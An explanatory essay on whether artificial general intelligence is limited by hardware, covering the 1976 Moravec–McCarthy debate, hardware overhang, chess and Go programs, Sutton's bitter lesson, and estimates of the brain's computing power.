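# Is artificial general intelligence limited by hardware?

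## What would it mean for hardware to limit AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do the range of cognitive work that people can do. Researchers have disagreed since the 1970s about what stands in the way of building one. Some think computers are too weak. Others think computers are powerful enough, or soon will be, but that nobody knows what program to run on them. The computer scientists Hans Moravec and John McCarthy were arguing about this in 1976. If hardware is the obstacle, AGI should arrive roughly when people can afford enough chips, so forecasters can try to estimate the date from price trends. The date is much harder to predict if it depends on someone having the right idea.

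Part of the disagreement comes from how people define AGI. Brian's *Diminishing Returns in Machine Learning Part 1* quotes a definition from the research funder Open Philanthropy, which counts a system as AGI only if it can learn nearly all valuable tasks quickly and do them "at roughly human cost or less". A program that matched a good scientist but cost a million dollars an hour to run would not qualify, though cheaper chips alone could later make it an AGI. Under a looser definition that ignores cost, the same program would be an AGI from the start.

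### The basic terms

An algorithm is a set of exact steps that leads from an input to a result. The work a computer does to carry one out is usually measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine performs each second. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares FLOP to a stock and FLOP/s to a flow. A machine that runs at one petaFLOP/s (10¹⁵ FLOP/s) for a day of 86,400 seconds completes 86,400 petaFLOP, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. In everyday use, "compute" can mean either.

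A chip's advertised FLOP/s is a maximum. The chip has to move numbers from memory to its arithmetic units, and memory bandwidth is the rate at which it can do this. If numbers arrive half as fast as the units can process them, the units are idle half the time. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) lists memory bandwidth among the factors that limit how useful a high FLOP/s figure is, along with how well a task splits into parts that run simultaneously.

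Nearly all leading AI systems today are neural networks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes these as layers of connected nodes that pass information forward, where each connection has a strength, or "weight". During training, the network processes examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. Training takes so much arithmetic because a modern network has millions or billions of weights.

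A scaling law is a formula, fitted to past results, that predicts a network's error from its size, the amount of its training data and its training compute. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, cites studies from 2020 and 2022 in which simple formulas of this kind predicted performance very well. But the formulas may not hold beyond the range of results they were fitted to, and a network that predicts text with low error may still be unable to do a person's job.

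### Three claims in one

"Hardware limits AGI" could mean any of the following:

- Existing machines are too weak to *run* an AGI, even if somebody handed over the finished program.
- Existing machines are too weak to *train* an AGI, even if somebody handed over the recipe.
- Existing machines are too weak for the *experiments* that would reveal the recipe.

One of these can be true without the others, but people often argue for one and conclude another. An ordinary gaming computer is enough to show the difference. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, reported in August 2025 that a single gaming GPU (a graphics processing unit, a chip with thousands of simple arithmetic units working in parallel) costing under $2,500 could run language models as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch added that developers of small models are more likely to tune them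 to particular tests, so the real lag may be somewhat longer.

A gaming card that can run a good model is still far too slow to train one. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the card sustained 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a round number used for illustration, that run would take 5 × 10¹² seconds, or nearly 160,000 years. The models that fit on a gaming card are much smaller than Grok 4 and take less compute to train, but even a run with a hundredth of the compute would take about 1,600 years.

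The same could be true of AGI. *The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap* estimates that a high-end personal computer could probably run an AGI, and reports that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the researcher Steven Byrnes have estimated the same. Even if they are right, training one could still take a data center. A machine that cannot run a neural network at a reasonable speed, however, is very unlikely to be able to train it, because training consists largely of running the network over and over and correcting it.

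Experiments also require compute, in addition to what the final training run uses. Suppose that training an AGI takes 10²⁷ FLOP and that a laboratory can run 10²⁸ FLOP a year. It could train ten AGIs a year if it knew how. But suppose it has a thousand candidate designs and must test each with a tenth of the compute of a full training run. The tests would take 10²⁹ FLOP, or ten years of the laboratory's entire compute, so it has plenty of compute for training but far too little for research. If a good theory then narrows the candidates to five, the tests take under three weeks. The laboratory could be described as short of either compute or ideas, which is a large part of why the dispute has lasted so long.

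### Substitutes and fixed proportions

A more precise question is which input is the binding constraint, meaning the one whose increase would speed progress most if the others stayed fixed. The answer depends on how the inputs combine.

Take two inputs, compute and ideas, and give each a number of units. In one version they substitute for each other perfectly, so that progress is simply their sum: a laboratory without a clever idea can try everything by brute force. In the other version progress requires them in fixed proportion, one unit of compute for each idea, so that progress equals whichever is smaller. An idea that nobody can test is worth nothing, and neither is a chip with nothing to test on it. Doubling compute then does the following:

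| Starting position | Progress if the inputs substitute | Progress if they come in fixed proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 compute, 20 ideas; compute rises to 20 | 30 → 40 | 10 → 20 |
| 20 compute, 10 ideas; compute rises to 40 | 30 → 50 | 10 → 10 |

When the inputs can substitute for each other, more compute always helps, and it hardly makes sense to say that either input limits the laboratory. The laboratory should buy whichever is cheaper. When the inputs must be used in fixed proportions, doubling compute doubles progress if compute was the scarce input and otherwise has no effect.

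Real research presumably lies somewhere between. Economists describe the whole range with one formula, which Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply to AI laboratories. Their inputs are research compute K and "cognitive labor" L, the thinking that produces ideas:

F = [γKʳ + (1 − γ)Lʳ]^(1/r), with r = (σ − 1)/σ

Here F is effective research effort, γ sets the weight on compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. A very large σ gives the adding-up version, and a σ near zero gives the fixed-proportion version. If K = L = 10 and the weights are equal, F = 10. Doubling compute then raises F to about 14.1 at σ = 1, but only to 13.3 at σ = 0.5, where even infinite compute would never raise it above 20. Whenever σ is below 1, holding either input fixed limits F in this way, so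 a laboratory with unlimited thinking and fixed compute would also reach a ceiling.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from spending and staffing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and got two incompatible results. When they counted raw compute, σ was 2.58, meaning that thinking can easily replace compute. When they counted how many experiments a firm could run near the size of its largest model, σ was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The second measure matters because a firm whose compute and largest model both grow tenfold can run no more full-size experiments than before.

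I would not put much weight on either number.

Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every firm in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. By contrast, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* attributes most of OpenAI's research and development compute that year to research and experiments, and the smaller part to final training runs. Whitfill and Wu warn that their near-zero estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed a lot over time. Whether experiment compute is a strong complement to research labour was still an open question in October 2026, when *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* noted the possibility but left it out of its model.

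Research also has more than two inputs. *[Prediction] We are in an Algorithmic Overhang, Part 2*, an essay by a writer who thinks hardware is not the problem, lists data, hardware, software too complicated for people to write, and missing theoretical insights as possible limits. So even if chips are not the binding constraint, the constraint could still be data or software complexity rather than a missing insight.

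### Hardware overhang

If ideas are the constraint, chips will keep improving before anyone works out how to build an AGI, because people want chips for other things. By the time somebody writes the program, the world may have far more hardware than one AGI needs. *Hardware overhang*, a page by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, uses that term for a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems exists before the software does. Once one such system exists, many more probably follow at once. If the software comes first, while the hardware to run it is still expensive, the first powerful systems stay rare for a while.

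Even a short delay can matter. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that AI chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. If that rate held during a ten-year wait for an idea, the same money would then run about 54 times as many copies of the same system.

Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg argued in a 2010 talk, which Sandberg summarised in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), that the bottleneck affects the speed of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems do AI research, produce better AI systems, and so on. If hardware is the bottleneck, the first human-level AI would probably use nearly all the computing power its makers can afford. That would leave little for extra copies, so the explosion could go only as fast as people build more hardware. If software is the bottleneck, human-level AI would probably arrive later, but the explosion would be much sharper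 because there would be spare machines to run many copies, or faster and larger versions. Sandberg concluded that it is hard to argue coherently for an AGI that comes late and gradually.

The argument works for running compute, but it is weaker when training needs much more compute than running, as it does for neural networks. *Measuring hardware overhang* notes that creating a neural network takes orders of magnitude more compute than running it. Suppose a laboratory trains an AGI with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP over 100 days, using chips that deliver about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. If one copy of the finished system needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (an illustrative figure), the same chips can run nearly 60,000 copies the day after training ends. Hardware was the bottleneck until training finished, yet there is still an overhang. A forecaster can therefore expect many AGIs at once without believing that ideas are the constraint.

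### What would extra hardware buy?

Spare hardware could be used to run many copies of an AGI or to give a single system more hardware, though it is unclear how much the latter would help. AI Impacts' *Effect of marginal hardware on artificial general intelligence* (2017) opens with "We do not know how AGI will scale with marginal hardware." The question is how an AGI's performance p changes when its quantity of hardware h increases and its algorithm stays about the same.

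If performance grows faster than hardware, then by the time a human-level system costs as little as a human, doubling its hardware will more than double its performance. Hardware might even have matched people's value for money earlier, with a machine that cost as much as a thousand people and did at least as much work. If performance grows more slowly than hardware, large machines are poor value, and many small copies may be better.

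The answer also depends on what p measures. AI Impacts imagines that each doubling of hardware adds twenty IQ points. The return is modest when measured in IQ, because each further twenty points takes twice as much hardware as the last. But a system twenty points above the smartest human might solve scientific problems that thousands of people had failed to solve, and the return measured in discoveries would then be enormous.

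AI Impacts had not investigated the question, but suggested looking at existing software, at brain size and intelligence among humans and across animal species, and at tasks that become possible only with more hardware. There is now more evidence from existing software. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, cites several studies in which AI systems improved smoothly as they used more computation at run time. An AGI that resembles current systems would therefore likely benefit to some degree from extra hardware. How much it would improve at work that matters is still unclear, because a smooth rise in test scores could accompany almost any pattern in scientific output.

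### The position in late 2026

Training compute for leading language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, doubling about every five months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* page on 5 November 2026. The same page reports that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one scale, has risen 14 points a year since the first "reasoning" models of September 2024. The scale is arbitrary, set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 166 in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. By 19 November, its successor GPT-6.2 Astra was level on the index with Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2, as the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #195*.

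Compute and capability have risen together, as one would expect if hardware were the constraint. But researchers also found better algorithms over the same years, so the two trends alone cannot establish whether more compute or better algorithms caused the gains in capability.

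## Why did Moravec and McCarthy disagree about raw computing power?

In the mid-1970s Hans Moravec, a graduate student at Stanford, was writing a program to steer a vehicle around obstacles using a television camera. His PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, ran about a million instructions a second and took several minutes to process each picture. Moravec concluded that slow computers were a major reason for AI's disappointing results. His advisor, John McCarthy, who had given artificial intelligence its name, disagreed. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that McCarthy thought existing computers were sufficient and that the field was waiting for theoretical breakthroughs, which he joked would take two Newtons and three Einsteins.

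### The argument from flight

In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, Moravec (1976) argued from animal evolution. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was something like a hydra with a primitive net of nerves, yet an octopus can work out how to pull the cork from a bowl and eat the lobster inside. Birds and mammals also developed their intelligence separately. Moravec thought that if evolution produced intelligence several times without foresight, engineers should be able to produce it fairly soon.

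Moravec expected people to build intelligent machines the way they had learned to fly. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible, but inventors with weak engines, such as Samuel Langley with his steam-powered aircraft, found it "heartbreakingly difficult". With a strong enough engine even a shingle will fly, and people can then learn aerodynamics by improving on bad aeroplanes. Moravec wrote that there were "known brute force solutions to most AI problems", but that they were impractical on the machines of the time, so researchers were looking for methods that needed less computing power and might not exist.

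The comparison with flight mixes two claims, and Moravec believed both. The first is that faster computers would give researchers intelligent machines almost at once if they already know the brute-force solutions. The second is that even if they don't, faster computers could help them find solutions by letting them try many bad programs and improve the best ones. Moravec had little patience for colleagues who wanted AI to be like theoretical physics, where they would first find the laws of intelligence and then easily build the machines. He wondered where space travel would be if rocket engineers had begun by looking for universal laws of rocket construction.

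Moravec estimated that the PDP-10 was about a million times less powerful than the human nervous system, and he thought the gap could close in ten years. The price of electronics had been falling tenfold every five years. He expected cheap microprocessors to bring a hundredfold drop over the next five years and the usual tenfold drop to follow in the five after that, making electronics a thousand times cheaper overall. In 1976 a million dollars bought a thousand small computers, each somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10. He expected the same sum to buy the equivalent of a million of them by 1986.

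Moravec's forecast slipped badly. By the end of the 1970s he expected to wait about 20 years for a supercomputer with enough power, and by the mid-1980s he expected a $10,000 machine to have it in 2020 or 2030. He had also raised his estimate of the brain's power from one trillion operations a second to ten trillion. In 2004 Virginia Tech spent about six million dollars linking 1,100 Macintoshes into a machine that could do ten trillion operations a second. A large laboratory could by then have bought ten times the power Moravec had asked for in 1976, but nobody had an AGI to run on it.

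Moravec could answer that AI researchers rarely got to use such machines. In *Robot*, Moravec (1998) describes a "big freeze" from 1960 to 1990, when the power available to a single AI program stayed near a million instructions a second. Computers became cheaper, but funding fell and laboratories spread what they had over more machines.

### McCarthy's reply

McCarthy replied to Moravec's paper in the same month with *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time could produce human-level intelligence or vision even with a billion times the processing power then available, a thousand times more than Moravec wanted. He also thought that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision, with good enough programs. But he accepted that the shortest path to AI "may well include"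 Moravec's million-fold increase.

These statements are more compatible than they seem, because a computer that could run the finished program may still be too slow for the experiments that lead to it. McCarthy and Moravec had similar views on the value of faster machines for research, but they disagreed strongly about whether anyone already had the programs. McCarthy called the sentence about known brute-force solutions "simply false".

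McCarthy was also unconvinced by Moravec's argument from animals. Brains consist of neurons because they evolved, he argued, but engineers can use designs that evolution could never reach. He therefore saw no reason for AI to copy neural networks, though he wondered whether he had misread Moravec on this point. Neural networks have since come to dominate the field, so animals turned out to be a better guide than he expected, although this doesn't show that other designs would have failed.

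### Running the program slowly

McCarthy's best argument was that a computer's speed affects when an answer arrives but not what it is. Somebody with a working vision program that runs a million times too slowly can still test it by starting it and coming back later for the result.

Moravec's own figures gave the length of the wait. He had supposed that the human visual system applies about a thousand simple operations, such as edge detection, to each image, and handles ten images a second. The PDP-10 needed 160 seconds to apply one such operation to a picture of a million pixels. For a single picture, then:

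1,000 operations × 160 seconds = 160,000 seconds

This is a little under two days. McCarthy added that the newer KL-10 should do it in 32,000 seconds, or about nine hours, and that Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. If a brute-force solution existed, Moravec should have been able to demonstrate it.

The PDP-10's limited memory would have mattered much less than its limited speed. A million pixels at eight bits each take up 8 million bits, and the machine's main memory held only 9.4 million, so most intermediate results would have had to go onto disk. But the disk at Stanford could transfer 6.4 million bits a second, so fetching a picture would have taken just over a second, which is little compared with 160 seconds.

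So the test was fair for vision, and Moravec had no program that could pass it. He had estimated how much work seeing requires, but his arithmetic didn't show which thousand operations to apply or how to get from their results to recognizing that a chair is in the way.

The test is much less useful for general intelligence. It works for vision because a glance takes a tenth of a second. With the same million-fold slowdown, an hour of thought would take 114 years, and a program that learned as a child does would need five million years to reach the age of five. Someone with a correct design for a learning machine in 1976 could not have run it long enough to prove to McCarthy that it worked. The absence of a slow AGI was therefore no evidence that the ideas were missing.

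### Research with slow experiments

Moravec kept the sentence about known brute-force solutions when he revised his essay, but *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978) adds a passage about his vehicle that is a much better answer to McCarthy, although it does not mention him. Each frame took several minutes to process. After changing the program, Moravec often had to run it on tens of images before he could tell whether the change had helped, which took hours. Many promising ideas would have slowed the program by another factor of 10 or 100, so a typical run would have taken days or weeks. Some needed almost no new programming. For example, he was nearly certain that the vehicle would do better if it took pictures more often than every two feet, but he couldn't reasonably try it.

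The same reasoning makes McCarthy's demonstration look discouraging. Suppose a researcher needs thirty pictures to judge a change, and each takes 160,000 seconds, or about two days. Judging one change would then take 56 days on the PDP-10, so the researcher could judge only six or seven a year. A two-day wait for each picture is tolerable if the program already works, but hopeless if it still needs thousands of corrections.

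This makes hardware a limit on experiments, a weaker and more defensible claim than Moravec's original one. It also raises a question that the economist Robin Hanson (1998) asked Moravec in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*: if progress depends on the power of each researcher's computer, why not dismiss most of the researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest?

Moravec answered with a small model. In it, a thousand researchers on ordinary workstations would each have enough power for full AI in year 20. If the same budget went to ten researchers with supercomputers, they would have it in year 14. But he doubted that ten people could get through enough trial and error by then, since many contributions depend on luck and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". He conceded that if a few researchers received 100 trillion operations a second overnight, other bottlenecks would limit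 progress. Hanson pointed out that the model still lacked a formula for how the rate of successful trials depends on the machines and the number of researchers. Twenty-seven years later, Whitfill and Wu tried to fit such a formula to AI laboratories.

### Chess and Go

McCarthy kept his view. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) says that computers had been fast enough for 30 years, but people didn't know how to program them. Those 30 years include the machines he and Moravec had argued about. He also says that, in general, if a computer needs a great deal of computation to do a task as well as a person, its programmers don't understand the mechanisms that would do it efficiently.

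McCarthy's favourite example was chess. McCarthy (1989) noted that the machine Deep Thought had beaten a grandmaster by using millions of times as much computation as the grandmaster did. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. According to its fact sheet, quoted in the trade publication Tech Monitor, Deep Blue had 32 processors and 512 dedicated chess chips, and could examine 200 million moves a second to Kasparov's two.

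McCarthy's review *AI as Sport* (1997) lists human ways of thinking that chess programmers had given up. People consider only the promising moves, but from about 1969 chess programs examined every move. A person who has seen why a move is bad will dismiss it in similar positions, whereas the programs rejected the same move millions of times. People also think about the king's side and the queen's side somewhat separately, so they would play almost as well on a board 32 squares wide, where a program that treated the position as a whole could not search deeply. McCarthy wanted tournaments with severe limits on computation because he was sure that champion-level chess needed "enormously less" computation than Deep Blue used.

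The comparison with Kasparov is less reliable than it looks, because the figure of two moves a second counts only the moves he was aware of considering. Moravec thought that most human skill is unconscious. He estimated that Deep Blue applied about 3 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second) to chess, and that the whole brain is equivalent to about 100 million. By those estimates Kasparov had about thirty times Deep Blue's computing power, though nobody knows how much of it he used for chess. McCarthy's rule therefore leads to opposite conclusions depending on what counts as a person's computation.

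Moravec also had the example of chess, which, unlike vision, had a known brute-force solution. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, traces the rise of chess programs from a rating of 800 in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997. He credits a handful of good ideas, stored openings and endings, and above all a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences machines could explore. The result surprised many computer scientists. McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, admits that he told his students a year earlier that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players.

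Go is harder to search than chess because a player has up to 361 possible moves, compared with about 40 in chess. A sequence of four moves can therefore be played in up to 17 billion ways in Go, compared with about 2.6 million in chess. McCarthy wrote in 1997 that a Go program would have to discard most moves without examining them and divide the board into regions, which nobody knew how to make a computer do well. In 2007 he still called the weakness of Go programs scandalous.

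In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. It used neural networks to pick out promising moves and judge positions, and used these to limit its search. McCarthy was therefore right that Go needed selective search. But nobody had to work out how to divide the board and program that in, because the networks learned what they needed from games. The later AlphaZero started without any human games. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) reports that it trained by playing millions of games against itself, while a person who played ten games a day for thirty years would play about 110,000. According to the paper, AlphaZero chose its moves in these games with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores the more promising lines of play in greater depth.

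More recent chess networks can play without searching during the game. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies BT4, a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project that follows AlphaZero's method. BT4 processes the position once and picks a move. The paper describes BT4 as grandmaster-level, but the match it reports, a 5–0 win over a player rated above 2100, is weak evidence because a grandmaster needs a rating of 2500. However, *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) also reports grandmaster-level play against humans from a network that does not search. The network in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) can even recognise a fortress, a defensive position that the stronger side cannot break into however many moves it tries.

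In at least two of these cases, the search happened earlier, during training. BT4's method trains a network on games in which tree search chose the moves. The network in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* learned from positions in 10 million human games, after the conventional engine Stockfish had searched and scored each position.

The size of BT4 gives an idea of how much more computation training takes than playing. If its attention layers (the parts that relate each square to the others) have the standard form, they alone take about 8 billion operations per move. A PDP-10 running a million operations a second would have needed a little over two hours for that, assuming it had somewhere to store the weights. It could have played its side of a 40-move game in about four days. Playing a million training games at the same rate, with 80 moves each and no search, would have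 taken 20,000 years.

McCarthy had predicted that programs would reach human level with far less computation once people understood the mechanisms of chess. He was right that good play needs far less search than Deep Blue used. But programmers achieved this with less search by using the computation for training, before they understood those mechanisms. Researchers are now analyzing the internals of the chess network BT4 to find out how it chooses its moves.

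### Sutton's "bitter lesson"

Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) restated Moravec's side of the argument when computers were much faster. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), claims that general methods which can exploit more computation beat methods built on human knowledge of a subject by a large margin. He thinks researchers miss this because their projects last only a few years. Over that time their computing power is roughly constant, so building in expert knowledge looks like the only way to improve a program. This helps for a while, but then progress levels off, computation keeps getting cheaper, and other researchers get better results with search or learning.

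Besides chess and Go, Sutton cites speech recognition. In a US government competition in the 1970s, some entrants wrote programs that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. They lost to entrants whose statistical methods used less of this knowledge and more computation. Early vision programs looked for edges and simple shapes, but Sutton says researchers have since discarded these methods in favour of networks that learn from examples.

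The history of computer vision supports McCarthy as much as Moravec. Moravec included edge detection in his estimate of the computation human vision requires, but a computer a million times faster running the vision programs of 1976 would mostly have detected edges faster. The field needed a different method as well as the power to run it. Once it had both, the added power made a dramatic difference. The blog post *The compute theory of everything* (2026) quotes the computer vision researcher Samuel Albanie, who spent months at Oxford designing specialised networks by hand, only to see a simple system with far more training compute overtake them in early 2021. Albanie now regards Moravec's essay as the origin of the compute theory. The post responds that compute is necessary but not sufficient. Sutton's argument is consistent with this, since it concerns which methods win as computation grows,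 not whether computation alone is enough.

The choice of examples is also a problem. Hanson objected in 1998 that Moravec's evidence came from chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition, which many AI researchers had avoided because they seemed to need so much computing power. Those researchers worked instead on problems where they thought the main thing lacking was knowledge. Sutton used nearly the same examples as Moravec. Chess and Go are also easier for computers to learn than most human work, because a computer can generate as many practice games as it needs and can always determine who won.

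The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton about a week later in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that the winning methods still relied on human ingenuity, only in different places. People design image recognition networks to recognize an object wherever it appears in the picture. Without that design, Brooks expected learning to take many orders of magnitude more computation. People also choose the rest of the network's structure, set up the training, and collect and label the examples. He wanted researchers to count everything a solution requires, including human work.

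Brooks is right that designing vision networks takes ingenuity, and Sutton partly concedes the point when he says that modern ones still build in "convolution and certain kinds of invariances". But a designer who builds in one fact about images and lets the network learn the rest does much less than one who tries to describe a chair. The same design also helps each time somebody trains a larger network with it.

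Brooks's economic objections have held up less well. He thought that training at a cost only very large companies could afford was "not a sustainable model" for progress. Universities did fall behind, but the companies kept paying for larger training runs. He also warned that individual chips were improving more slowly and using too much power. He compared the roughly 2,500 watts a self-driving car needs for computation with the 20 watts a human brain needs. But those figures measure only electricity, and the car's computers may be doing far more calculation than a brain, or far less.

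## Do today's computers match the brain?

No instrument measures how much the brain computes, so comparing its computation with a computer's is much harder than comparing how many watts they use. In 1976, Moravec estimated the brain's computation in two ways. He scaled up from a part of the brain that a program could imitate, and he multiplied the number of the brain's components by their speed. Most later estimates use one of these two methods.

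### Moravec's million PDP-10s

Moravec took his figure of a thousand operations per image from anatomy. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that applies one simple operation, and he assumed that it works as hard as the neurons near the retina. He treated the million fibres of the optic nerve as a million pixels. At ten images a second, that makes:

1,000 operations × 10 images per second = 10,000 million-pixel operations per second

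The PDP-10 took 160 seconds for each operation, which made it 10,000 × 160 = 1.6 million times slower. Moravec then reduced his estimate by a factor of ten, to roughly 100,000 PDP-10s, because a program need not apply every operation to every part of every picture. These figures assumed hand-written machine code. In interpreted Lisp, a language popular with AI researchers, the same work would have taken 10 to 100 times as many machines.

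His second estimate covered the whole nervous system. He assumed 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not firing and able to change once a millisecond:

40 billion neurons × 1,000 changes per second = 4 × 10¹³ bits per second

To put the PDP-10 on the same scale, Moravec counted the states it could reach. Each microsecond it could execute any of 2²⁷ combinations of instruction and storage location, which is 27 bits, or 27 million bits a second. The order of instructions often makes no difference to the result, and correcting for this reduced the figure to 8.5 million. Moravec put the brain's figure at about a million times the PDP-10's, but with the corrected figure the ratio is nearly five million.

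This is a strange way to measure computation, since a device that produced random noise would score very well. Moravec also assumed every neuron could change state a thousand times a second, when most fire about once a second or less. And he ignored synapses, the connections between neurons, though each neuron has thousands of them. The first mistake raises his total and the second lowers it, so his answer is close to some modern estimates largely by luck.

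Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, returned to the retina, judging that computer vision programs would need 1,000 MIPS to match its edge and motion detectors. The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, so he estimated that matching it would take 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second, and compared this with Deep Blue's power. The estimate is a hundred times the 1976 figure of a million PDP-10s.

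### Carlsmith's four methods

The most thorough attempt is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote for Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any cognitive task a brain can do. In his summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), he compares estimating this to counting the bricks in the only bridge across a river. That many bricks are enough to build a bridge there, but a better design might need far fewer.

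Carlsmith gave most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the signals that pass between cells. A neuron that fires sends an electrical pulse, or spike, to other neurons through its synapses. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and Carlsmith thinks the average neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second, so about 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arrive at synapses each second. In a simple model each arrival costs about one FLOP. Carlsmith allowed up to 100 in case the real process is more complicated:

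10¹³ to 10¹⁵ arrivals per second × 1 to 100 FLOP = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

He separately estimated the computation needed to determine whether each neuron fires. At 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s for each of 10¹¹ neurons, this also comes to 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He thought learning might fit in the same range, but he was much less sure of that. He doubted that the brain's other signals, such as slower chemical ones, would add much.

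The functional method follows Moravec's first route. Carlsmith objected that the retina not only detects edges and motion but also anticipates movement and adapts to light. Neural networks that predict the retina's output suggest 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the retina alone, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure, and 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ for the whole brain. But these networks may use far more arithmetic than the retina's task requires.

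Carlsmith also estimated the brain's computing power from the visual cortex. An efficient image classifier takes about 10⁹ FLOP per picture, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at ten pictures a second. His middle case assumes that people use 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain's capacity for this kind of classification, and that a program as good as a person would need a hundred times the classifier's computation. That gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain, but he described these assumptions as "very made-up".

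He used physics to estimate an upper limit. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, and ordinary FLOP erase bits. An ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could therefore do at most about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. This doesn't strictly limit what matching the brain requires, because the brain may not work through anything like FLOP. Several experts were still confident that the real requirement is far lower.

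The fourth method starts from how fast the brain moves information. AI Impacts estimated this rate from spikes passing through synapses, then used the ratio of communication to arithmetic in large supercomputers to get 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The AI researcher Paul Christiano compared the brain's communication with that of a single data-center chip, which would suggest 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less. Carlsmith had not checked either estimate.

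Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, given the right software, and that there is a less than 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed. He warned that neuroscientists have no consensus on this, and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have favoured low estimates.

### Why other estimates are lower or higher

Estimates of the computing power needed for human-level AI differ widely. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, calls 10¹⁴ FLOP/s "a very conservative upper bound" on what AGI needs. In an essay comparing the brain with deep learning, machine learning researcher Tim Dettmers (2015) put the brain at no less than 10²¹ FLOP/s and concluded that a technological singularity this century is unlikely.

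All three totals come from the same multiplication:

| | Synapses | Spikes per neuron per second | FLOP per spike at each synapse | Total FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | 10¹⁴ | 0.1–1 | 1 | 10¹³–10¹⁴ |
| Carlsmith | 10¹⁴–10¹⁵ | 0.1–1 | 1–100 | 10¹³–10¹⁷ |
| Dettmers | 8.6 × 10¹⁴ | 200 | 6,250 | 1.1 × 10²¹ |

Byrnes differs from Carlsmith mainly over how much arithmetic a synapse needs. He thinks one FLOP per spike is plenty, partly because of a theory he finds plausible, in which dendrites, the branches that receive a neuron's signals, do little more than AND and OR operations.

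Byrnes also thinks that a sensible program would need far less than this, because it would not have to imitate neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator that is multiplying them, which takes orders of magnitude longer. Byrnes gives the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 video game console that ran at about 3 megahertz. One programmer struggled to imitate it perfectly on a 3-gigahertz PC, but less faithful imitations had run the same games on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. Byrnes guesses that the reduction for the brain might be a factor of 100, and says that he offers no justification for the number. Programmers who wrote the less faithful imitations could see at once whether a shortcut had broken the game, but nobody yet knows which details of a neuron can safely be left out.

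Dettmers gets his much higher total from two assumptions. His neurons fire 200 times a second, while Carlsmith's fire at most once. He also models each neuron as something like a small neural network, because dendrites can produce electrical spikes of their own. Byrnes (2021), in *Comments on The Singularity is Nowhere Near*, sets out the calculation:

8.6 × 10¹⁰ neurons × 200 × (10,000 synapses × 5 time steps) × (250 branches × 5 time steps) ≈ 10²¹

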